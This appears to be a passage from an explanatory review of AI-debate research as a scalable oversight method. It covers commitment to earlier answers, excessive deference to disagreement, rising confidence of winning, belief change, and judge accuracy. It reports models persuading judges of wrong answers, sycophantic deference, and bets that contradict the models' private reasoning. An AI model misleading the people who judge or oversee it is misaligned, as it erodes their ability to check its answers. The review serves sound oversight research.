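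Gemma changed its first answer 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0 per cent of hidden answers and 39.2 per cent of visible ones. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its final confidence in that answer was about 21 points too high, although it had received no new information.

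Some of the difference is due to chance, because a model that answers the same question twice sometimes gives different answers unless it can see the first one. The reported averages imply that Gemma changed about 12 per cent of its answers when it couldn't see its first answer and received no advice. But chance can't account for the 46-point gap when the adviser disagreed, or for the rise in confidence.

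Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the effect:

- *Copying.* Gemma might simply repeat the visible letter without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It dropped the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own correct answers, so it was still processing the question.
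- *Text in the prompt outweighing stored knowledge.* They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the first answer were both there to read. Gemma still changed its mind only 17.2 per cent of the time with its answer visible, against 33.2 per cent with it hidden.
- *Anchoring on any earlier answer.* They told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect vanished, with changes of 31.3 per cent when the answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible.

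The experiment with invented cities is the closest to a debate, because debaters can also see the story. It suggests that being able to reread the line about the price of the boat would not be enough to stop Bob's earlier statements from influencing him.

The most surprising of the three results is that Gemma gave no extra weight to the other model's answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model may treat its earlier answer as a sign of the evidence that produced it, much as a person might think "I must have had a reason". But an answer from a similar model would be almost as good a sign. Their other suggestion, that a model is driven to stay consistent with its own answers, fits the result better. They also found the basic effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

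### How far contrary advice should move a model

In the same experiment, Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. They compared Gemma with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a probability.

Suppose Gemma picks b with 80 per cent confidence, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If a is correct, the adviser picks it 70 per cent of the time. The new probability of b is then:

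(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

An ideal observer loses 17 points of confidence but keeps its answer. If the adviser had picked b instead, the observer's confidence would have risen 10 points, to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after disagreement. After agreement, it rose 1.10 times as far, which is nearly correct. In the example, a fall 2.58 times as large as the ideal observer's would take Gemma's confidence from 80 per cent to about 37 per cent, and it would switch to answer a.

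An ideal observer abandons its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Against an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time, it switches when its confidence is below 60 per cent, but Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 92 per cent. An adviser who is right 50 per cent of the time is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence, yet Gemma still usually switched when its own confidence was below 77 per cent.

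Kumaran and colleagues suspect that RLHF is the cause, because it may teach models to defer to whoever disagrees with them. They distinguish this from ordinary sycophancy, which would also exaggerate the effect of agreement.

In this case, seeing its first answer brought Gemma's final confidence closer to the right level. On average, its confidence was 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. Gemma still overreacted to disagreement when it could see the answer, by a factor of about 2.0 after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing it. But its commitment to that answer offset its tendency to give in.

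In a debate, earlier speeches could similarly keep Alice, who is defending the correct answer, from abandoning it too easily after a confident rebuttal. They could also keep Bob on the wrong answer. It is less clear that debaters would overreact to each other as Gemma did to its adviser. The adviser gave only a letter and an accuracy figure and had no apparent motive to mislead, whereas debaters give reasons and know that their opponents are trying to win.

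### The investment task with a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In half the trials, the model made the first $10 million decision itself. They later reminded it of this choice in the prompt and told it that its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, a predecessor had made the decision.

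The model did not escalate its commitment to its earlier choice. After bad results, it gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Under Staw's effect, the first amount would have been larger. When the division had done well, the model gave it about $14 million regardless of who had chosen it.

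This result is compatible with the Gemma experiment. Gemma was answering the same question again, usually with no better evidence than before. In the investment task, the second decision was a new one about future money, and five years of losses were strong evidence against the first choice. A model might repeat its answer when asked the same question again and still respond sensibly to strong evidence when making a new decision.

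Barkett and colleagues then had two instances of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding. All of these trials involved a failing division. When the prompt described the two as peers who would decide together, 249 of 251 pairs (99.2 per cent) escalated. When it described one as a vice-president with the final say and the other as an assistant who could only advise, 115 of 249 pairs (46.2 per cent) escalated. Both arrangements allowed the same number of messages, so longer discussion can't explain the gap.

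Perhaps two peers with a joint task look for something to agree on, and the earlier investment is the obvious choice. A shared task also made Deutsch and Gerard's students more compliant. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, students behind partitions who had written nothing down made 12.47 errors on average, compared with 5.92 without the offer, even though going along with a wrong answer hurt their group's chances. Two debaters are also peers, but each wins by finding fault with the other's case. The 99.2 per cent is therefore more reason to worry about copies of a model working on the same side than about copies opposing each other.

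It is unclear how much money the pairs moved, because the average shares of money listed for the two arrangements, 0.462 and 0.992, are the same numbers as the escalation rates and can't average to the overall share of 0.487 in the same table. Barkett and colleagues also scored the model working alone in dollars but the pairs by whether they escalated, so the two are hard to compare directly.

In the last experiment, the prompt gave the model an elaborate personal stake by asking it to play a vice-president who had championed one division for over twenty years. The division was in decline, and the character's stock options depended on it. The character was also going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget.

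This shows that a prompt can get o4-mini to favour a failing division, but it is weak evidence of escalation. Barkett and colleagues ran no version without the personal details, so they could compare the result only with an even split, and they can't say which detail mattered. The stock options alone give the character a selfish reason to support the division, so a model that plays the part faithfully will favour it without misjudging its prospects. The 2,000 trials of one prompt are also not 2,000 independent decisions, since the spread of the answers implies that about half were exactly 64.61 or 83.60 per cent.

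Barkett and colleagues accept that the scenario is extreme and that other models may behave differently. Their experiments together suggest that whether a model escalates can depend heavily on the role and companions the prompt gives it, but they don't show how often debaters escalate. The models in both papers date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less prone to either effect, so the percentages are best read as examples of what can happen.

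### A debater's own words in the transcript

A debater's prompt contains the transcript so far, including its own speeches under its own name. This resembles the condition in which Gemma could see its first answer, except that Gemma had written only one letter, while the debater has written several paragraphs defending an answer it did not choose.

The planted answer about even numbers is the closest these experiments come to an assigned wrong answer, and Gemma abandoned it about three times in four. But it is harder to work out why Ilse sold her boat than which of two numbers is even, and Bob has supplied arguments for the wrong answer himself. He may therefore be less likely to notice that it is wrong, or less willing to drop it.

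The coin toss assigned Bob the fear answer, but he chose the line about the hull and the claim about frightened sellers himself. If commitment affects debaters, it may tie them to particular arguments more than to the side as a whole. A debater could then spend its last speech defending a claim its opponent has already refuted, even when it has a better one available. This would waste the judge's attention and might also contribute to the rise in debaters' confidence of winning that researchers have recorded in AI debates.

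To separate the effect of commitment from the effect of the arguments, an experimenter could stop the debate after the last round, release Bob from his role and ask three copies of the model why Ilse sold the boat. The first would see the transcript with Bob's speeches labelled as its own, the second would see the same transcript with those speeches attributed to a different model, and the third would see only the story. Any difference between the second and third copies' answers would come from reading the debate. A difference between the first and second could come only from the attribution, because the two prompts would otherwise be identical.

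If the result with Gemma holds for whole speeches, changing the label alone would remove the second difference. Experimenters could then try the same change during a debate by telling Bob before each round that he is taking over from another debater. He would still have to defend the fear answer but would have less reason to stand by a bad argument for it.

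## What happens to AI debaters' confidence and beliefs during a debate

In early 2025, Prasad and Nguyen tracked the confidence of ten language models as they debated policy motions in pairs. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each debate, Prasad and Nguyen assigned one model to propose the motion and the other to oppose it. One of the six motions was that governments should regulate private space activity instead of running their own. Each model privately bet from 0 to 100 on winning after each of its three speeches (opening, rebuttal and closing).

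They ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. The table shows the average bets.

| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, with a note that each has exactly a 50% chance | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

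When the opponent was a different model, nine of the ten models raised their bets by a statistically significant amount. Gemma 3 27B's bets rose most, from 67.5 to 88.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell slightly, from 65.4 to 64.0. Prasad and Nguyen say they left out the note about the 50 per cent chance in the condition with visible bets, but the prompt they print for that condition includes it, so it is unclear whether those models saw the note.

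Human debaters can also be confident at the start. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which US college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average, although their individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

### Why the bets should average 50

Every debate has one winner and one loser, so the two sides' chances of winning always average 50 per cent, even if one side has the easier case. Prasad and Nguyen tried a panel of six AI judges, which gave the opposing side 71.7 per cent of the wins, but set the verdicts aside, partly because the panel was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of debates. If opponents did win that often, they should have bet about 72 and proposers about 28, which still averages 50.

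In a single debate, both sides can reasonably bet more than 50, because each debater bet after writing its own speech for the round but before it could read the other side's. If both have just written unusually good rebuttals, both have some reason to bet high. But across 60 debates, accurate bets must average 50, because only 60 of the 120 debaters win. In debates between different models, the average closing bet was 33 points higher than that.

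In debates between different models, both sides bet more than 75 in 61.7 per cent of cases. Accurate debaters could do this in at most a third of debates. When both sides bet more than 75, one of the bets loses, so for such bets to win 75 per cent of the time, there must be at least two other debates in which only one side bets that high and wins. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75 per cent chance, but the two sides had read different things, so accurate debaters could sometimes both bet that high. None of the 120 closing bets between different models was 50 or lower, although half of the debaters must have lost.

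The rise from 50.0 to 57.1 is weaker evidence of escalation than it looks, because part of it corrected bets that had started too low. About half of the rise came from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went from 36 to 54, and Qwen Max, which went from 43 to 62. Two others, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, finished where they had started, at about 50, and the other six rose by 2 to 9 points.

### What might push the bets up

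Debaters may have bet high at the opening because each had read only its own speech by then. This imbalance doesn't explain why their bets then rose, because it shrank as the debate went on. A debater's own speeches made up two of the three it had read by the rebuttal bet and three of the five by the closing bet.

The speech instructions are a better candidate explanation. In the rebuttal, each debater had to fill in sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win". In the closing speech, it had to explain why any points it had lost did not undermine its case. Each debater therefore placed its later bets right after writing out reasons to expect victory. This resembles the biased search that may lead human debaters to believe their assigned side.

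Prasad and Nguyen tested a remedy that fits this explanation. They asked models to consider why the opponent could win as well as why they themselves would. In debates between two copies of the same model, the average bet then rose from 67.0 to 70.1, a gain of about 3 points instead of 11. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when it was in fact another copy, reduced the gain to 6.7 points. Either instruction may also have worked as a hint to bet lower.

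The debaters could also reread their own earlier speeches, and Gemma 3 12B became too confident in an answer just from seeing that it had given that answer before. Prasad and Nguyen never hid the earlier speeches, so their results can't separate this effect from the effect of the instructions.

There is also a problem with the bets themselves. Prasad and Nguyen later used another model to check the bets against the debaters' private reasoning, and described the betting rules to it. A winner receives both its own bet and its opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. If winning earns a debater the amount *b* that it bet, on top of the opponent's bet, and losing costs it *b*, then a debater with probability *p* of winning gains on average

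*pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* = (2*p* − 1)*b*

from its own bet. To make the most money, it should bet 100 whenever *p* is above one half and nothing whenever *p* is below. The prize that Schwardmann and colleagues offered human debaters, by contrast, was most likely to go to people who reported what they really thought.

Most bets were well short of 100, so the models don't seem to have exploited these rules much. When a debater's private reasoning included a probability, the checking model found that it didn't match the bet in 9 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. The bets are probably a fair but rough record of how likely the models said they were to win. They don't measure what the models thought of the motions, which Prasad and Nguyen didn't ask about.

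### Stated beliefs before and after a debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after a debate. They paired models from different developers and chose questions on which the two disagreed. Half of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists give a loud performance without all the necessary permits. The other half were possibly unsafe requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse.

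Geng and colleagues told each model in its prompt that it could argue for its own view and that the other model would start with an opposing one. They did not assign sides at random. After ten rounds, they repeated the original question, with the whole discussion still in the model's prompt, and asked for both a choice between two statements and a rating from 0 to 100.

| Model | Changed its choice | Average movement away from its opening view (points out of 100) |
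|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 |

Since there were only two statements, a model that changed its choice had switched to its opponent's. In the last column, a move from 80 to 50 would count as +30, and a move from 80 to 95 as −15. All four averages are positive, so on the whole these models moved away from the positions they had defended instead of becoming entrenched in them.

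Some of the movement may have little to do with argument. A model can give a different answer when someone asks it again, and a rating that starts near one end of a scale has more room to move towards the middle. The unsafe requests are also unusual, because safety training gives models a strong reason to refuse, whoever argues better. There was also no judge to win over, so a model lost nothing by conceding.

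Geng and colleagues also ran one-sided discussions, in which one model was assigned to change the other's mind. If defending a view entrenches it, models should change their choice less often in debates than in these discussions. GPT-5 did, changing its choice in 54.7 per cent of debates and in 61 to 73 per cent of one-sided discussions, depending on the persuasion technique. DeepSeek V3.1 changed slightly more often in debates, and the other two models showed no consistent difference. This is weak evidence that arguing back made GPT-5 less likely to change its view, but there was no general pattern across the four models.

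A model's stated belief isn't always a good guide to its actions. When Geng and colleagues asked what the models would do in a matching situation, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions changed in 40.0 per cent of cases after a debate, although its stated belief changed in only 24.9 per cent.

### How a debater can expect to win and still change its mind

The two sets of results look contradictory, because one shows models becoming surer of victory and the other shows them abandoning their views. But winning depends on the judge. In the invented case, Bob has to argue that Ilse sold her boat out of fear. Suppose that after the opening speeches he gives this answer a 40 per cent chance of being true. If he expects the judge to pick the true answer 80 per cent of the time, his chance of winning is

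0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Alice then points out that the price of the boat was exactly what Ilse's brother owed, and Bob's belief in the fear answer falls to 10 per cent. However, he thinks his lines about the storm went down well. He now gives himself a 60 per cent chance of winning even if the debt is the true answer, and still 80 per cent if it is fear:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62

His bet should rise from 44 to 62 even though he now believes almost the opposite of what he is arguing.

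This shows only that confidence in winning and belief that a position is true can diverge, since no debater in either study answered questions about both. Prasad and Nguyen's models had to keep to an assigned side and explain why they were winning. Geng and colleagues' models, which were mostly newer, argued for their own views and could drop them. Any of these differences might matter more than whether the debaters were asked about winning or about truth.

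### When models argue for their own answers

Researchers also use debate without a judge to improve models' answers. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's arguments and may then revise their answers. This work can show how a model responds when another model attacks its answer, but it can't show whether arguing an assigned side changes beliefs, because the models start from their own answers.

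In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) paired Qwen3-32B with a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on 10,112 questions about cause and effect, all with known answers. One model answered first and the other checked its reasoning. If they disagreed, the first could defend its answer or change it, and after a defence the second replied once more. The models still disagreed at the end on only 148 questions. They had initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 3,792 hardest questions and 7 per cent of the 3,160 easiest, so at least seven in eight disagreements must have ended with one model changing its answer.

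The debate usually helped. Accuracy rose from 84.2 to 89.4 per cent for Qwen3 and from 78.0 to 87.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90 per cent confidence.

Models that defended their answers reported no loss of confidence after criticism, and those that changed their answers often became more confident than before. Vamosi had instructed the first speaker to be confident, so the high figures aren't surprising, but they do suggest that a model is confident in whatever answer it currently gives. A debater that says it is 95 per cent sure may still change its mind after one good objection, so a rise in confidence is poor evidence that it has become harder to persuade.

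Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that newer models changed their answers much less. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debated in groups of two or three on 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Depending on the grouping, 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of final choices matched the initial ones.

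The models often had little to disagree about, so this isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. When not told to be friendly or hostile, they strongly agreed with 65 to 92 per cent of the messages they received. Their responses to objections are more informative. Qian's results imply that, in two-model debates, a model changed its choice after an objection 20 to 25 per cent of the time when all the models were versions of GPT-5.6, and about 12 per cent of the time when they came from different developers. Most of these changes came from models that also said they strongly agreed with the objection. Geng and colleagues had selected questions on which the models disagreed, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

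Qian then tested whether an objection weakens a model's support for its own earlier statement. The two open models read either the real objection or neutral filler of about the same length, then rated the statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Where both sides had kept disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 5.81 after the objection and 6.74 after the filler, so the objection lowered its support a little. Inkling's support barely changed, averaging 6.84 after the objection and 6.97 after the filler. The test could hardly have detected an increase in support, because the ratings after the filler were already close to the maximum.

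A model may become entrenched in its answer as soon as it has given one. When Qwen3.8-27B had seen only the question, it gave the option it later chose a probability of 45.9 per cent. Just before its first debate turn, with its initial answer now in the prompt, it gave that option 93.0 per cent, and this changed little over its later turns. Qian attributes the jump to the model having stated an answer. That is plausible, but Qian turned off the models' reasoning to read these probabilities, so the first figure may be low partly because the model had not yet thought about the question.

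### Agreement among identical models

Another problem is that debates between copies of one model tend to settle on whichever answer most debaters started with when the initial answers lack variety, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper analyses this with a mathematical model from Choi and colleagues (2025), in which each debater keeps a tally of support for each answer and updates it with every answer given, including its own.

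Suppose two identical debaters each start with three marks for the debt and two for fear. Each gives the debt a 60 per cent chance, and in this mathematical model each also answers "debt" 60 per cent of the time. A round adds two marks to the tally, and on average 1.2 of them go to the debt. The expected new belief is

(3 + 1.2) / (5 + 2) = 0.60

A single debate may push the pair towards either answer, but the average belief across many debates doesn't change. Identical debaters can therefore come to agree through discussion without becoming more accurate. Zhu and colleagues propose starting with more varied answers and training models to give more weight to well-founded confidence.

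The calculation assumes that debaters say what they believe. With assigned sides, each round adds one mark for the debt and one for fear, whatever the debaters think. Their belief in the debt falls to 4/7, or about 57 per cent, and approaches 50 per cent as the rounds continue. Debaters who took assigned speeches for sincere opinions would become less sure of the right answer, regardless of which side they argued.

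Alice and Bob can avoid this mistake because they know how they got their sides. But Gemma gave too much weight to an adviser's bare disagreement, so models may not always discount a speech properly. An assigned debate might leave a debater too uncertain about the truth, which is a different problem from being too attached to its side.

### Measuring entrenchment directly

To test for self-persuasion, an experimenter would ask Bob, outside his role as a debater, which answer he believes, both before the coin toss and after the debate, and would have other copies of Bob debate with the sides swapped. If copies that defended the fear answer chose it more often afterwards than copies that defended the debt answer, the experimenter could conclude that arguing a side changed their stated beliefs.

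To show entrenchment, the experimenter would also need strong new evidence against the fear answer, such as a letter in which Ilse says she sold the boat for her brother. The experimenter would show the letter to copies that had defended the fear answer and copies that had only read the debate, choosing copies from both groups that were equally sure of that answer. If 90 per cent of the readers changed their minds but only 60 per cent of the former debaters did, defending the answer would have made it harder to give up. Repeating the question after an unrelated conversation would show whether the effect lasted.

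Prasad and Nguyen assigned sides but asked the models only about winning, while Geng and colleagues asked about beliefs but let the models choose their own sides. Qian came closer to testing how an assigned side affects beliefs, in a supplementary experiment with 300 cases. Partway through a debate, Qian privately told one model to argue against the message it had just read. The model's opponent then changed its choice in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent when the debate continued normally.

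Every model in Qian's debates gave its current answer with each speech, so the data may show whether the models told to object came to agree with their own objections. Qian reports only how their opponents' answers changed. The objecting models' answers would not settle the question even if they were reported, because the models gave them while still instructed to object.

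## How often judges choose the wrong answer after a debate

The debate about why Ilse sold her boat has worked if the judge picks the correct answer, the debt, whatever Bob comes to believe. Researchers measure this with judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly after the debate. Most experiments offer two answers, so a judge who guesses is right about half the time.

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless we know how accurate the judge would have been without it. Some researchers compare debate with a judge who sees only the question and the two answers. Others compare it with consultancy, in which the AI has no opponent. The two comparisons can disagree about whether debate helps. If a judge is right 70 per cent of the time unaided, 60 per cent after a consultancy and 65 per cent after a debate, then debate is better than consultancy but worse than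 no help at all.

### Why consultancy scores are low

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, about half of the human consultants had to defend the wrong answer, and they persuaded the judge in 40 per cent of cases. Judges were right in 74 per cent of all human consultancies, so they must have been right about 88 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer. The table applies these accuracy rates of 60 and 88 per cent to 100 questions and varies how often the consultant defends the wrong answer.

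| Questions on which the consultant is wrong | Correct verdicts when the consultant is right | Correct verdicts when the consultant is wrong | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 74% |
| 20 | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 82% |
| 14 | 76 of 86 | 8 of 14 | 84% |
| 0 | 88 of 100 | none | 88% |

Judges in the same experiment were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate. They would have done as well with a consultant that was wrong on only 14 questions in 100, assuming they stayed equally suspicious. If they knew that the consultant was usually right, they would presumably trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes.

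### Short debates about a story the judge could read

The first experiments with written debates found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, with questions from QuALITY, a collection that most later studies also used. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue in up to 500 characters for answers chosen in advance, and to pick one to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended.

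The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes also the quotations for both answers, and sometimes the arguments as well. They were most accurate with the quotations but no arguments, less accurate with both, and least accurate with only the story.

The workers may hardly have read the arguments. Their median time was 57 seconds with the two paragraphs of arguments and 54 seconds without them, so they must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. The two writers had also worked independently, so neither argument answered the other.

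Parrish and colleagues dealt with both problems in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten writers added rebuttals to the existing arguments. The judges were the better-performing half of a trial group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

When these judges had the story and the quotations, they were right on 74.8 per cent of questions and wrong on 17.5 per cent. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right on 72.2 per cent and wrong on 20.7 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under a new scoring rule that made it better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, they were wrong on about 13 per cent of questions with or without the arguments.

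This comparison was a hard test of debate because the judges who saw no arguments still had the story and a set of well-chosen quotations. It shows that arguments added little to good evidence, but not how judges would do without any evidence.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, but debaters could show them short quotations and judges could question the debaters. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers did not test judges without help, but in 91 per cent of cases judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent, so unaided they would probably have been right about half the time.

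Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 human debates and 74 per cent of 96 human consultancies. The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04), and the two conditions were not fully matched because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only partway through. Still, judges had seen an average of only 3.5 per cent of the story by the end of a debate, and the researchers estimate that even someone who had read all of it would agree with the official answers about 92.5 per cent of the time.

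Someone argues for the wrong answer in every debate, but in only half of the consultancies. The effect of having an opponent is therefore better measured by comparing debates with only the consultancies in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. People arguing for a wrong answer won 40 per cent of the time in consultancies and 16 per cent of the time in debates.

When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, the pattern reversed. It won the judge over to a wrong answer in 13 per cent of consultancies and 22 per cent of debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily as a consultant that judges often caught it, and that judges can never be as sure that a consultant is telling the truth. These percentages are based on fewer than 90 debates and about 40 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer. Still, an opponent seems to protect the judge mainly against advocates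 who are good at defending wrong answers.

Michael and colleagues also read the roughly 24 human debates that had ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes giving a debate several labels. In 46 per cent, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument. In 29 per cent, the debater arguing for the wrong answer had exploited a mistaken intuition of the judge's. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8 per cent, or about two debates. In the consultancies that went wrong, the most common problem was the judge's failure to get the key evidence out of the consultant (52 per cent).

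This suggests that persuasion bias caused fewer errors than missing evidence did. But judges may not notice when style sways them, and in those cases the bias wouldn't appear in a transcript.

The accuracy figures also don't show how confident the judges were. Under the experiment's logarithmic scoring rule, which deducts a little for each extra round, a judge who stops immediately and reports 50 per cent scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. Although they were right 74 per cent of the time after consultancies, they would have scored better by reporting 50 per cent immediately.

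Confident mistakes explain how this can happen. A judge who always reports 95 per cent and is right 74 per cent of the time scores on average

0.74 × log₂(0.95) + 0.26 × log₂(0.05) ≈ −1.18

even before the deduction for extra rounds. Debates between two copies of GPT-4 did little better than the consultancies, with an average of −1.20.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also hid the story from judges, but they had language models write all the speeches, over three rounds. The table shows judge accuracy when the debater or consultant was GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

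| Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 21 human judges answered 47 questions. Their unaided accuracy was measured on a different set of 24 questions, because someone who has read a debate about a story can't judge that story afresh. The difference in questions probably matters little, since accuracy after debates in which judges asked no questions stayed between 86 and 92 per cent across several question sets.

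GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5 per cent of the time when it could read the story itself. Debate closed about 63 per cent of the gap between a judge who knows nothing about the story and one who has read it ((76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48)). Consultancy closed about 13 per cent.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 drafts of each speech, and a second model that could not see the story picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths and gave each one a rating like those in chess. Each debater also had separate ratings for defending correct answers (*C*) and incorrect ones (*I*). When two copies of a debater meet, the chance that the correct side wins is

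1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400))

This is also the judge's expected accuracy. A gap of 200 points between *C* and *I*, for example, gives 76 per cent.

Judge accuracy therefore depends on the gap between the two ratings, not on how high they are. If extra persuasiveness helped both sides equally, the judge would be right just as often as before. In the tournament, more persuasive debaters had larger gaps, and judges were more accurate when copies of those debaters debated each other. With consultants, however, picking the most persuasive drafts helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and judge accuracy fell.

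Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. In a debate, the same method of picking drafts also improves the opponent's replies, which may be why the wrong side did not gain in debates.

This is good evidence against the worry that skilled advocacy must mislead judges, at least when both sides are equally skilled and software checks the quotations. But a debater's rating depended more on its model than on the choice of drafts, so some of the improvement may come from understanding the story better. The debaters also had obvious weaknesses. In 67 per cent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly.

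Model judges also had biases unrelated to the evidence. GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer speeches, and all the model judges were affected by which debater's answer came first. Khan and colleagues limited the length of speeches and had the model judge each debate twice, with the order swapped. Their results are for debates with these precautions, and judges might do worse without them.

### Why the early results disagree

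The results probably differ mostly because the story was hidden from the judges in the two later studies. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look for evidence themselves, while the later judges had only what the debaters showed them, so any relevant quotation helped them a lot.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the arguments contributed beyond the quotations. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. The online workers in Parrish and colleagues' study also did best with quotations alone. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments seems to come from having two opponents search the story for evidence rather than from their arguments. Alice's quotation about the price of the boat may help the judge more than her explanation of it, and Bob's explanations may mislead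 the judge. The judge still needs Alice to quote the price, though, because Bob would never have done so.

Debate mostly stopped helping when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard tests, and on nine of them it did better with ordinary prompting than with a debate. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also did not improve when it read debates between copies of GPT-4. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tested, but clearly beat unaided answers only where the text was hidden from the judge. Among recent models, Carro and colleagues found that debates made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge and may have made Claude Sonnet 4 a less accurate one.

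Questions from the judge made little difference to accuracy. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges were slightly less accurate when a model could ask questions during the debate. This is surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate toward points that are still unclear.

The effect of length is less clear. Parrish and colleagues' second experiment included rebuttals and still found no benefit, so the lack of rebuttals can't fully explain why their first experiment found none. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo judged about as well as before, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after the second round. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and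 after two.

Human judges may need to see the debaters reply to each other at least once. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had stopped a quarter of the human debates they got wrong after the opening speeches, before either debater could answer the other. When a model was judging, accuracy improved with length in consultancies but not in debates, perhaps because repeated questioning made the judge less likely to agree with the consultant.

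### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge: 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A copy of the same model, the critic, decided for itself whether the solution was right and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

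Nobody had to defend an assigned position. The comparison condition was open consultancy, which Roger proposed in *Open consultancy* (2024) and in which the AI argues for an answer it chooses. Here, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer test than making a consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Elasky and colleagues did not use plain accuracy, because a judge who approves everything looks good when most solutions are right. They calculated an F1 score for each type of solution, correct and incorrect, and averaged the two to get macro-F1. F1 is

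2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*)

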